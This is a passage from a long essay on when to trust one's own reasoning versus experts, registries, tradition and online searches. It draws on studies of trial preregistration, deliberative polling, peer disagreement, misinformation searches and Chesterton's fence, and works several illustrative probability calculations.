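Many other things changed around 2000 that could also help explain the large drop. Ordinary care for heart patients kept improving, which made it harder for a new drug to add any benefit, and the institute became more involved in running its trials. All the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of these changes. Kaplan and Irvin say their comparison doesn't show that registration caused the drop. Of the 25 later trials, 18 had received their first funding before the registry opened in 2000, so most were registered after the work had begun.

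Their best evidence is that researchers in 12 of the 25 later, registered trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measurement other than the primary outcome. If those researchers had been free to choose which result to emphasize, the later trials might have looked almost as successful as the earlier ones.

Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same years avoids some of these problems and yields much smaller differences. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, studied 322 trials in many areas of medicine. Trials registered late or not at all tended to show larger benefits, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. According to *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?*, 53% of registered acupuncture trials found a statistically significant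 result, compared with 56% of unregistered ones.

How much researchers commit to in advance seems to matter more than whether they register their studies. In *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur and Cook examined 15,992 test results from randomized experiments in leading economics journals for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Registration alone made no meaningful difference, but registered studies with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking.

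Some psychology journals go further and decide whether to publish a study before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that 44% of 71 such studies supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary ones. Researchers may choose this format for ideas they are less sure of, which would explain part of the gap. But the format also removes the author's main reason for wanting a positive result, since the journal will publish the paper either way.

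Researchers don't always follow the rules. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* reports that a fifth of the registered trials it examined, from gastroenterology and hepatology journals between 2017 and 2021, were registered late. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that many researchers changed the primary outcome after their trial had started, and that these changes were associated with significant results. Outsiders could discover the changes because the registry records them. A registry lets critics check whether researchers followed the rules, but it helps little if the entries are vague or nobody looks at them.

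### A weekend of deliberation

A deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, tries to improve the discussion of questions like how many refugees to admit, for which voters can't register a primary outcome. In 2019, America in One Room brought together more than 500 registered voters from across the United States for a long weekend to discuss five issues, including immigration and health care. They received balanced briefing papers, talked in small groups with trained moderators, and questioned experts who disagreed. A control group that didn't attend answered the same poll questions before and after the event.

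The control group shows what would have happened without the weekend. If support for a proposal falls from 60% to 45% among those who attend, and from 60% to 55% in the control group, attending probably accounts for only ten of the 15 points. Fishkin and his colleagues reported in 2021 that Republicans and Democrats who took part moved substantially closer together on policy and felt less hostile to each other. The French students who discussed de Gaulle had become more extreme, but most of them already agreed, and they had no invited expert to contradict them.

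The experiment mainly measured whether people's views moved closer together, not whether they moved closer to the truth. We also can't tell from it which part of the weekend mattered. The briefing papers might have caused most of the change, or people might have softened their views because they had met and liked somebody from the other party.

### Deferring to polluted sources

Few people spend a weekend questioning experts, and nobody can do so on every subject. In *Bad Beliefs* (2021), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that it is rational to defer to others on most questions. Like Henrich, he stresses how much people's knowledge depends on others. A person who can't check climate science still has evidence about whom to believe, such as a speaker's qualifications, how many experts agree and whether the speaker seems to be on the listener's side. Levy thinks people respond sensibly to these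 cues and end up with bad beliefs mainly because others have polluted the cues, for example by running journals that will print almost anything for a fee.

Suppose half of all medical claims are true, and that 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones appear in a respectable-looking journal. A reader who believes whatever appears there will be right 90% of the time. If dishonest publishers then make 60% of the false claims look equally respectable, the reader will be right only 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, of the time, despite being no lazier or more biased than before. Levy therefore puts more hope in cleaning up the sources than in teaching people to do their own research.

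If Levy is right, trial registration also helps people who know nothing about medicine, because looking up a registry entry is easier than assessing a trial. But the acupuncture trials suggest that registration alone would be a poor cue, and trials registered late are also labelled "registered".

Levy's account explains less when the experts themselves are wrong. Patients who let physicians bleed them were following excellent and genuine cues, including the physicians' training and agreement with one another. Deference only passes on what the experts believe, so someone still has to argue with them. This also makes it risky to remove sources as pollution, since whoever chooses them may also remove the dissenters who would have caught the mistake.

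### When everyone shares the mistake

Witch trials had many of the features that are supposed to make argument reliable. As Henrich and Muthukrishna point out, people in many societies have held inquests after unexpected deaths, presented evidence, argued, reached verdicts and executed witches. (Their English example fits less well. In 1944 a jury convicted the medium Helen Duncan under the Witchcraft Act, which punished people for pretending to have magical powers.) A defendant could argue that she wasn't a witch, but would have had little success arguing that witches didn't exist. Nobody at the trial had much reason to question the standard of evidence the court used to test the accusation.

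Adding critics doesn't solve this problem if they all think alike. If three reviewers each miss half of a report's errors, and do so independently, only 12.5% of the errors are missed by all three. But if 30% of the errors come from an assumption that all the reviewers share, and so all of them miss those errors, the figure rises to 32%, even though each reviewer still misses half overall. Adding more reviewers can't bring it below 30%. Tetlock and Mellers give reviewers who are too alike in outlook as one reason a procedure that looks careful can fail.

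Mercier and Heintz think experiments help here, provided scientists agree beforehand on what the results would mean. An experiment can surprise everyone at once. Ambition also helps. Dunbar found that scientists readily accept an unexpected result early in a project if it challenges a core belief of their whole field. Few have a personal stake in such a belief, and anyone who overturns it can become famous. A sceptic in a court that hunted witches had less to gain and might have come under suspicion.

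### Rewarding the winner

Any rule that rewards people for doing well gives them a reason to look as if they are doing well. Tetlock and Mellers describe how the food company H. J. Heinz paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying in advance for services, both at the company's expense. Forecasters paid for accuracy could likewise pick easy questions or describe their errors as "almost right".

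Judging people by how carefully they work avoids rewarding luck, but they can put their effort into looking rigorous. Tetlock and Mellers therefore favour exploring ways to combine it with judging people by their results. They also point out that scoring results can protect dissenters. An analyst whose colleagues call her careless for disagreeing has a way to prove them wrong if somebody recorded everyone's predictions.

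Even a well-meaning audience can reward the wrong behaviour. Gersen and Stephenson (2014) explain in *Over-Accountability* that rational citizens with too little information will sometimes reward leaders for bad decisions and punish them for good ones. Suppose voters think there is an 80% chance that their town needs a dam. Half of all mayors are experts who know whether it does, and the other half guess. If every mayor acts on their own judgement, experts build the dam 80% of the time and guessers 50% of the time. A mayor who builds it therefore has a 62% chance of being an expert (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5)), while one who refuses has a 29% chance (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5)).

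Voters who want an expert should re-elect the mayor who builds. But this gives an expert who knows the dam is unnecessary a good reason to build it anyway. Leaders can also influence voters' opinions directly. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock notes that people at the top have far more resources to manipulate the views of those below them than those below have to resist. An honest mayor could explain why the town doesn't need the dam, but voters can't check the explanation, and a guesser could give one that sounds just as good. Refusing to build becomes safer for an expert only if voters are likely to find out before the next election whether the town needed the dam.

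## How far should a person trust their own reasoning?

Voters who can't tell an expert's explanation from a guesser's learn very little from finding one convincing. Scott Alexander had this trouble as a young man with books of pseudohistory. He read *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky rewrites the chronology of the ancient Near East, and thought it was obviously right. Then the rebuttals seemed obviously right to him, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds.

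Alexander escaped by reading other cranks. Each had a theory that seemed practically proven, but the theories contradicted one another. One traced the story of Noah's flood to the loss of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. Most of the theories had to be false, so he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors of archaeology. If somebody now offers him a brilliant new account of the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense and keep his old opinion. He calls this habit epistemic learned helplessness.

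### When being convinced is evidence

Alexander says that his refusal follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose a surprising claim about ancient history has a 5% chance of being true, and that 90% of true claims of this kind and 80% of false ones sound convincing to you. Out of 1,000 such claims, 45 true ones (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.9) and 760 false ones (1,000 × 0.95 × 0.8) would convince you. A claim that has convinced you therefore has a 45 ÷ 805, or 5.6%, chance of being true, so you have learned almost nothing from the argument.

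The answer depends heavily on how often false claims sound convincing:

| False claims that sound convincing | Chance that a convincing claim is true |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 83% |

Alexander is right that a person in the top row should ignore the argument. But the calculation doesn't support his refusal to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right, because that chance is 5% both before and after the argument. A 5% chance of being wrong hardly matters when the question is about the Bronze Age, but a patient with a 5% chance of having the wrong diagnosis may want somebody to check it.

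How far people should trust their own reasoning depends on the subject. In Trouche, Sander and Mercier's experiment with the bat-and-ball problem and others like it, arguments for the right answer often changed students' minds, while arguments for a wrong answer never misled students who had been right. On problems like these, being convinced is very good evidence that an argument is right. Ancient history is harder to judge, because Velikovsky could choose from thousands of facts that his readers had never heard of, and they couldn't see what he had left out. The arguments that reach us are also not a random sample. Even if only one false theory in a hundred comes with a convincing argument, that may be the one that gets published.

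We can get some idea of which row we are in by reading the best case for the other side before deciding. If it convinces us just as much, our conviction is no guide on that subject. Our past changes of mind also help us judge. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander recalls that at 15 he thought minimum wages obviously helped the poor, at 20 that they obviously hurt them, and at 25 that they probably helped after all. By 30 he had found large reviews of the research, and surveys of economists, on both sides. Someone with that record should doubt that the next good argument will settle the question.

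Alexander mostly trusts his own reason and applies epistemic learned helplessness only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks less educated people should apply it more widely, because swindlers and smooth-talking politicians could otherwise talk them into anything. Mercier's evidence suggests that most people already resist strangers' arguments fairly well. Alexander also defends doctors who ignore exciting new studies until others have repeated and reviewed the research, because many such studies turn out to be wrong.

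The habit of refusing weird conclusions is only as good as the opinions people start with. Alexander points out that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work, so somebody who grew up there and refuses all weird conclusions will believe in astrology for life. He accepts that people without this defence are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but adds that they are the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong. If everybody adopted his policy on ancient history, a mistake would last for as long as the professors agreed on it.

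### Deferring to experts

The philosopher Michael Huemer makes a more general case for deference in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005). He imagines an ordinary person who wants a true belief about a public controversy, but would rather have no belief than a false one. This person might adopt the view of most experts, which Huemer calls credulity, or suspend judgement. Teachers usually recommend a third option, critical thinking, which Huemer defines as weighing the evidence and arguments without regard to who accepts them.

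Huemer compares choosing between expert judgment and one's own reasoning to choosing between two measuring devices, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Anyone who could use only one would choose the better device, even if the worse one was their own eyes. When experts agree, as they do about evolution, an amateur who studies the question will either reach the same answer and gain nothing, or reach a different one and probably be wrong. When experts disagree, as they do about gun control, people who know far more than the amateur have failed to settle the question, so the amateur's firm conclusion deserves little trust.

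It seems wasteful to ignore either your own opinion or an expert's. Suppose an expert who is right 80% of the time says a claim is true, while you, who are right 60% of the time, independently think it is false. If the claim was as likely to be true as false to begin with, the expert's opinion makes the odds 4 to 1 in its favour, and yours lowers them to 8 to 3, or a 73% chance that it is true. Your opinion should make you a little less sure, but the claim is still more likely to be true than false. If five such experts independently agreed, the odds would be 1,024 to 1 before counting your opinion, which would then hardly matter.

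Huemer thinks even this small benefit isn't worth the risk, because people who try to combine the two will probably give their own impression too much weight. Experiments by Trouche and colleagues support him, since people moved only about a fifth of the way towards someone else's estimate. But his argument is weaker when the experts aren't independent. If four of the five learned their view from the fifth, the odds are closer to 4 to 1 than to 1,024 to 1.

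Huemer also allows exceptions. No expert has published an opinion on whether Sarah and Martin should live in Brooklyn, so they have to think about it themselves. People may also do better than experts who are too biased to weigh the evidence seriously, provided there is reason to think the experts are more biased than the public. He cites the philosopher Hilary Kornblith's argument that intelligence can make bias worse. That idea has lost some support since researchers failed to replicate the finding that people who are good with numbers are more biased about gun control.

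Huemer's critics reply that people can't defer sensibly without thinking critically. A patient who consults a surgeon instead of a faith healer has already judged who the experts are, and may also have to judge whether they agree and whether the question is in their field. This is a fair objection to Huemer's definition, since few teachers tell students to ignore expert opinion altogether. But most of his advice still holds, because people can think critically about the experts and still leave them to evaluate the evidence.

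He also has a good question for those teachers. Suppose a student who has passed a critical thinking course studies whether moral statements can be true or false, concludes that they can't, and tells the professor. The professor probably wouldn't adopt the student's view just because the student had reached it. But if the student's method is too unreliable for the professor to rely on, it is hard to see why the student should rely on it.

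Some philosophers answer that thinking for oneself has other benefits. Vaidya, in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, connects its value with developing an identity as a critical thinker. Dellsén, in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, argues that it benefits the group rather than the thinker. For example, each of the nine judges who form their opinions before hearing the chief justice makes the court more reliable by not deferring, even if the chief justice is the best judge among them.

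Grundmann, in *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, holds instead that the ideal of unrestricted critical thinking is partly to blame for the public's distrust of experts. Dellsén and Grundmann can both be right if their views are applied to different decisions. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine should rely on experts, while a researcher deciding what to investigate next may help everyone by following a hunch that most colleagues reject.

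### Disagreeing with an equal

Deferring to another person doesn't help when both of you are equally well informed. The philosopher David Christensen gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. Suppose Sarah calculates $43 each and Martin calculates $45. They have done this many times, and each is right 90% of the time.

Before they compared answers, each could be 90% sure. Their answers differ, so at least one of them is wrong. The chance that Sarah is right and Martin wrong is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the chance of the reverse is the same. The chance that both are wrong is 0.01. These add up to 0.19, so Sarah and Martin each have a 0.09 ÷ 0.19, or 47%, chance of being right. Philosophers who hold a conciliatory view say that both should lower their confidence to about this level until they have checked.

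Philosophers who hold a steadfast view say that Sarah may sometimes keep her confidence. If she added correctly, the numbers on the bill support $43, and Martin's mistake doesn't change that. Thomas Kelly has defended a view of this kind. But Martin can say the same about $45, and neither can tell by introspection which of them made the mistake. The steadfast view may be right about what the evidence supports, but it gives Sarah no way to find out whether she is the one entitled to keep her confidence.

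The answer itself can show who probably made the mistake. If Martin had said that they owe $450 each, more than the whole bill, Sarah could be nearly certain that the mistake was his. Reasons can also settle the matter. Once Martin explains that he added the tip twice, they no longer need a rule for disagreement. Mercier and Sperber would recommend talking it through, which is easy with a bill.

Moral and political disagreements are harder, because people have no agreed record of who has been right before. Someone who opposes the death penalty may take a friend's support for it as a sign of poor judgement, then decide that the friend is not an equal and ignore their view. People who reason this way will never count anyone who disagrees with them as an equal. It is safer to judge the other person by things both sides can agree on, such as how much they have read and whether they describe opposing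 arguments accurately.

### Can reasoning show that we shouldn't trust reasoning?

The conciliatory view holds that people should lose confidence in a belief when others just as able as they are reject it. Some equally able philosophers reject the conciliatory view itself, so by their own standard its defenders should lose much of their confidence in it. Adam Elga, who has defended the view, replied in 2010 that it has to make an exception for itself, because no coherent method can recommend abandoning itself. Others object that this exception seems designed to protect the view.

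Huemer faces a similar objection. Most professors of logic and epistemology seem to favour critical thinking, so a reader who defers to experts should reject his conclusion. He answers that he is writing for the professors, who can't defer to expert opinion on a new argument until some of them have judged it. If they accepted his view, ordinary readers would have good reason to accept it too. This answer is consistent, but it gives ordinary readers no reason to accept the view before the professors do.

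The general objection is that anyone who argues against trusting reasoning has to rely on reasoning. Alexander is a skilled writer, and his essay is the sort of convincing argument he warns about. This is a good objection to distrusting all reasoning, since a person who did so would have no grounds for the distrust, but it doesn't work against distrusting some reasoning. Someone who sees well in daylight can establish that they see badly at night. Alexander reached his conclusion by noticing that theories which contradict each other can't all be true, which is far easier to check than Velikovsky's dates.

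People who want to rely on tradition instead have the same difficulty. A woman whose parents belong to different religions can't decide which one to follow by deferring to tradition. She has to compare them somehow, probably by reasoning.

### Examining one's own beliefs

Philosophers have long advised people to step back and examine their beliefs. *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* (Ambardekar, 2024) responds to Kornblith's 2012 critique of this advice. Kornblith thinks that reflection is valuable only if it reliably leads to the truth, and that psychologists have shown it doesn't.

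One of his arguments is that people can't check their reasons for a belief because they often don't know what those reasons are. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to judge the quality of stockings laid out in a row. Participants chose the stockings at the right-hand end four times as often as those at the left, but said they chose them for their knit or workmanship. Ambardekar answers that people can improve a belief without knowing where it came from. For example, a detective who can't say what first made him suspect the butler can still go through the evidence again and discover that the butler's employer planted it.

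Kornblith also argues that going through the evidence again rarely helps. People remember what supports their view and examine the rest more harshly, so they may come away surer of a mistake. Ambardekar grants this for people who reflect alone, at least for the sake of argument, but says Kornblith has overlooked reflection with others. Somebody who disagrees will raise objections we would have missed or brushed aside. Disagreement also gives us a reason to look again, because one of us has misread the evidence if we both have the same evidence, and one of us may have worse evidence if we don't.

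In one of Ambardekar's examples, residents and officials met to discuss muggings in a neighbourhood of New Haven, Connecticut. The police wanted confrontational measures, such as parking a patrol car at the corner of the dangerous block. A mixed group that included engineers and accountants chose solar lamps for a bridge, and the lamps reportedly worked very well. The case also counts against deferring completely to experts, because the police were the experts here. But it is a single success, and other neighbourhoods may have held similar meetings and chosen something useless.

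Ambardekar claims only that Kornblith's evidence doesn't show reflection with others to be unreliable overall, and doesn't claim to show that it is reliable. Some of the evidence for reasoning in groups looks implausibly good. Ambardekar cites a book reporting that nobody in groups of three or more got any of three trick questions wrong. By contrast, only 32% of the online participants solved the card puzzle after discussing it. Kornblith's pessimism about solitary reflection doesn't hold in every case either, since people who thought again about false headlines believed them less. His critique fits best when people look for flaws in an answer they have already given and defended.

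People with nobody to argue with can sometimes guard against their own bias by setting their criteria in advance. For example, someone choosing a school can write down what would count against each one before visiting any of them. High staff turnover is harder to overlook once it is on the list, just as a clinical trial's planned outcomes are harder to change once researchers have registered them.

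### Doing your own research

Most people today check a claim by looking it up. Teachers and technology companies encourage this, but until recently hardly anyone had tested whether it helps. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in the United States with popular news articles, most of them published in the previous two or three days. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. Some participants were encouraged to search online before rating the articles, and others were not. In three of the experiments, the same people rated the articles before and after searching.

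| Experiment | Rise in share who believed false articles | Rise in share who believed true articles |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, new articles | 5.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Same people, new articles | 7.1 points | 2.1 points (could be chance) |
| Same people, articles 3–6 months old | 6.6 points | 4.7 points |
| Same people, articles about COVID-19 | 6.7 points | 3.0 points (could be chance) |
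| Separate groups, with searches recorded | 10.7 points | 15 points |

In the first experiment, the share who believed a false article rose from roughly 30% to 36%. In the second, 17.6% of those who had correctly judged an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly judged it true changed their answer to false.

To find out why, the researchers asked participants in the fifth experiment to install a browser extension that recorded their Google results. When people searched for a false article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% when they searched for a true one. About 9% of searches were just the article's headline or web address, and 77% of those returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches.

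One false article said the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included both words, 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of the searches that included "famine" without "engineered". Reliable outlets had no reason to use the phrase, so people who copied it into a search mostly found pages repeating the same story, and could easily mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

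Belief in false articles rose among people who got at least a tenth of their search results from unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people who search carelessly may differ from careful searchers in other ways. But even the people with the best results were no better at rejecting false articles than people who hadn't searched.

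In the experiments, searching mostly made people more willing to believe whatever they were checking. Since most news is true, this doesn't show that searching is generally harmful. If 90 of every 100 articles someone looks up are true, the figures from the first experiment imply that searching would lead them to accept about 6.5 more true articles and 0.6 more false ones. But people are told to search when something looks suspicious, and a much larger share of those articles will be false.

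Results also depend on the subject. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports that 104 people who had watched misleading videos found them less credible after searching the internet. They hadn't found the videos very credible to start with, and their average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Viewers who already have doubts may search for different things than readers who paste in a headline.

### Are conspiracy theorists too independent?

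People who believe conspiracy theories often tell others to do their own research, which suggests that they trust themselves too much and other people too little. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Robert F. Kennedy Jr. shows the fallacy of 'doing your own research'* offers some evidence for this, describing a 2023 study in which people who felt positive about doing their own research were more likely to believe misinformation about the pandemic. But such people may like the phrase because they already distrust scientists, and may rely on themselves no more than others do.

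Experiments on behaviour mostly support this. In *Conspiracy believers claim to be free thinkers but (Under)Use advice*, Sacha Altay and colleagues (2023) gave 864 people in Britain and Pakistan tasks on which they could take advice. People more inclined to believe in conspiracies used the advice about as much as everyone else, although how participants said they used others' opinions didn't always match what they did. In *Do Your Own Research (?)* (2026), Baudouin, Altay and Mercier asked whether a general wish to make up one's own mind attracts people to conspiracy theories. In a perceptual task, they found only a weak link between believing in conspiracies and preferring first-hand evidence.

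Nobody has reason to suspect a plot in these tasks. Someone who accepts a stranger's help with a picture may still reject everything a health ministry says. The results therefore suggest that conspiracy theorists differ from other people mainly in whom they trust. If so, advising them to be less independent would achieve little, and they might reasonably answer that they already listen to plenty of people.

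Overconfidence is another possible cause. *Nobody Knows Better* reports that people who overestimated their knowledge of climate change were more likely to believe conspiracy theories about it. But when the researchers manipulated overconfidence in an experiment about COVID-19, they found no evidence that it affected belief in conspiracy theories.

Nearly everybody overestimates how much they know on their own. *Too humble for words* describes research in which people rated their ability to answer questions without the internet more highly when they had access to it. In other research, people thought they could explain a natural phenomenon better after hearing that experts understood it. They seem to confuse what their community knows with what they know themselves. Someone who has spent an evening reading about vaccines may therefore feel able to judge the evidence, even though they have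 mostly learned that other people can judge it.

Levy thinks most people should defer to experts on most questions, but still sees some use in amateur research. In *Do your own research!*, Levy (2022) recommends reading about an expert subject to understand it better, without expecting to confirm the experts' view or refute its rivals.

### Burke, Hayek and Chesterton's fence

Inherited practices often have no experts to consult. The cooks who put ash in their corn meal knew as much about the custom as anyone around them, and they thought it was unnecessary. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), the British politician Edmund Burke argued that people in such a position should usually trust the custom. He thought that each person's "private stock of reason" is small, and that people do better to draw on what nations have accumulated over the ages. He also believed that a state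 needs some means of change to survive, but he wanted reformers to repair institutions instead of starting again.

Burke's argument depends on earlier generations having added something of their own to the customs they inherited. If each generation just copied its parents, as most of Rogers's snerdwumps do, a custom may reflect the judgement of only one person who died centuries ago.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) and later books that people follow many rules whose purpose they don't know, and that these rules have survived because groups that followed them did well. This explanation, which is close to Henrich's, doesn't require anyone in the past to have been wise. Hayek thought that people could criticise any particular rule, but only while taking most of the others for granted. He didn't consider himself a conservative, and the 1960 book ends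 with an essay explaining why.

The most popular advice on the subject comes from the writer G. K. Chesterton. In a 1929 book, he imagines a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer refuses to let him until he can explain what the fence is for. Chesterton reasons that whoever built the fence must have had a purpose.

Chesterton's test is sensible for fences and laws, which people design. It works less well for the customs that interest Henrich, which may never have had an intended purpose. If nobody ever knew why the ash mattered, a reformer who must first learn the reason will have to wait until a chemist discovers it. Finding a reason can also give false confidence. A cook might correctly work out that ash loosens the skins of the kernels and makes them easier to grind. She would then pass Chesterton's test, but if she bought a mill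 and stopped using ash, she would expose her family to pellagra.

His advice does show that being unable to explain a practice is poor evidence that it is useless. Alexander, a psychiatrist, applies this to his patients on Slate Star Codex. Many autistic people make repetitive movements, such as flapping their hands, and can't say why. A psychiatrist can easily argue them into admitting that the movements do them no good, but they then tend to avoid that psychiatrist and keep making the movements. Alexander himself hates making phone calls. When he was young, his parents won every argument about it, and the only result was that he had to make more calls.

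### How much does survival prove?

A custom's age, like an argument's persuasiveness, is evidence in its favor only if useless customs would usually have died out and false arguments would usually have failed to persuade. Suppose 10% of the steps in old recipes protect people from something, and 80% of protective steps last for five generations. If only 20% of laborious, useless steps last that long, the probability that an old laborious step is protective is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. If the useless steps are so appealing that 80% of them last too, the probability is still 10%, so a step's age is not evidence that it protects people.

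An unpleasant or tiring custom that has lasted without coercion therefore deserves more respect than an enjoyable one. But bloodletting shows that sick people can find even unpleasant things appealing.

Even a small chance that a custom prevents harm can justify keeping it. Suppose a step in a recipe will take a cook 500 hours over her lifetime, and leaving it out might cause an illness that she would give up 20,000 hours to avoid. She should keep the step if the chance that leaving it out causes the illness is above 2.5% (500/20,000). Keeping it can therefore be the right choice even when she correctly thinks it is probably pointless. The same calculation applies to a family soaking bitter manioc, provided they have the time and enough to eat while they wait.

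This reasoning is easy to abuse, because anyone who wants to protect a ritual can threaten a bigger disaster. By this logic, if the harm is equivalent to losing 20 million hours, the cook should keep the step even if there is only a one in 40,000 chance that it matters. Most people sensibly refuse to live by arguments in which a huge imagined harm outweighs any doubt about whether it exists. Keeping 40 such customs would also take 20,000 hours, as many as the illness would take.

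### Fast feedback and small trials

The 2.5% figure assumes that the cook decides once and never learns anything more. Suppose instead that the step takes 25 hours a year for 20 years, and that leaving it out does damage worth 1,000 hours a year, which stops as soon as she resumes it. If the damage takes *t* years to notice, she loses 1,000*t* hours and saves 25*t* before she goes back to the old recipe. If the step was useless, she saves all 500 hours. The break-even chance is then

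500 ÷ (500 + 975*t*)

| Time before she notices the damage | Keep the step if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 2.5% |
| 5 years | 9.3% |
| 1 year | 34% |
| 1 month | 86% |

If a step has a 31% chance of being protective, the cook should keep it when the damage from leaving it out would take five years to appear, but she can try leaving it out if she would notice the damage within a year. She can trust her own reasoning more in the second case, even though it is no better, because she will soon find out if she is wrong.

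Feedback doesn't help if the first mistake is permanent, as it can be with konzo, which can paralyse someone for life. If leaving out the step caused all 20,000 hours of harm within a few weeks, she would find out quickly but too late, and the threshold would go back to about 2.4%. At the other extreme, one of Alexander's patients can stop flapping their hands for a week, see whether they feel worse, and start again if they do.

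Other people can learn from a mistake that the person who made it can't undo. Suppose 100 households all follow the custom, and one of them leaves out the step for a few weeks while the rest watch. If nothing happens, all 100 save 500 hours each, or 50,000 in total. If the harm occurs, one household loses 20,000 hours and the others keep the step. The trial is worthwhile for the village unless the chance of harm is above 50,000 ÷ 70,000, or 71%.

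No household would want to go first, though, because the threshold for that household alone is still about 2.4%. This is the practical version of Dellsén's point, since questioning a custom may be a bad bet for the person who does it but a good one for their neighbours. A village that wants to improve its customs may have to reward volunteers or promise to look after them, and at least avoid punishing them for being different.

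Small trials can also miss rare harms. If leaving out the step harms only 5% of households, a trial in ten households will miss the harm about 60% of the time (0.95^10). With sixty households, the chance of missing it falls below 5%. When a harm is rare and slow, no village can run a large enough trial. A village may learn more from neighbouring peoples who have never followed the custom, provided they eat and live in much the same way.

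### Customs that hurt other people

The cook in these examples spends her own time and risks her own health. If she also feeds her children, they share the risk without having agreed to it. She may reasonably try the shortcut on her own dinner before theirs, but a child might be more vulnerable, so her staying well wouldn't prove that the food was safe for them.

Keeping a custom can also harm people who had no say in it. Slate Star Codex recommends tolerating odd behaviour that nobody can explain, but only if it doesn't hurt anyone else. One reason for this limit is that the harm is no longer uncertain. Suppose a girl would give up 15,000 hours to avoid the suffering a practice causes her, and the practice is meant to prevent a possible harm equivalent to 20,000 hours. The practice would need a 75% chance of working to be worthwhile, and a custom's age will rarely make anyone that sure.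 Another reason is that selective copying can spread a custom despite the harm to its victims, as it did with footbinding.

Footbinding also shows that a custom can make sense for each family and still be bad for all of them. While most men's families wanted brides with bound feet, parents who refused to bind their daughter's feet risked her chances of marriage. Parents reasoning alone might well have concluded that they had to continue the custom. According to the political scientist Gerry Mackie, Chinese reformers around 1900 founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. A family that joined could give up the custom without ruining its daughter's marriage prospects.

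A custom that hurts other people can be justified, but those who want to keep it need evidence like the evidence for vaccines. Parents are right to let nurses give babies painful injections because researchers have compared vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones. A person may spend 500 tedious hours of their own on a custom because their ancestors might have known something, but that possibility doesn't entitle them to break a child's feet.
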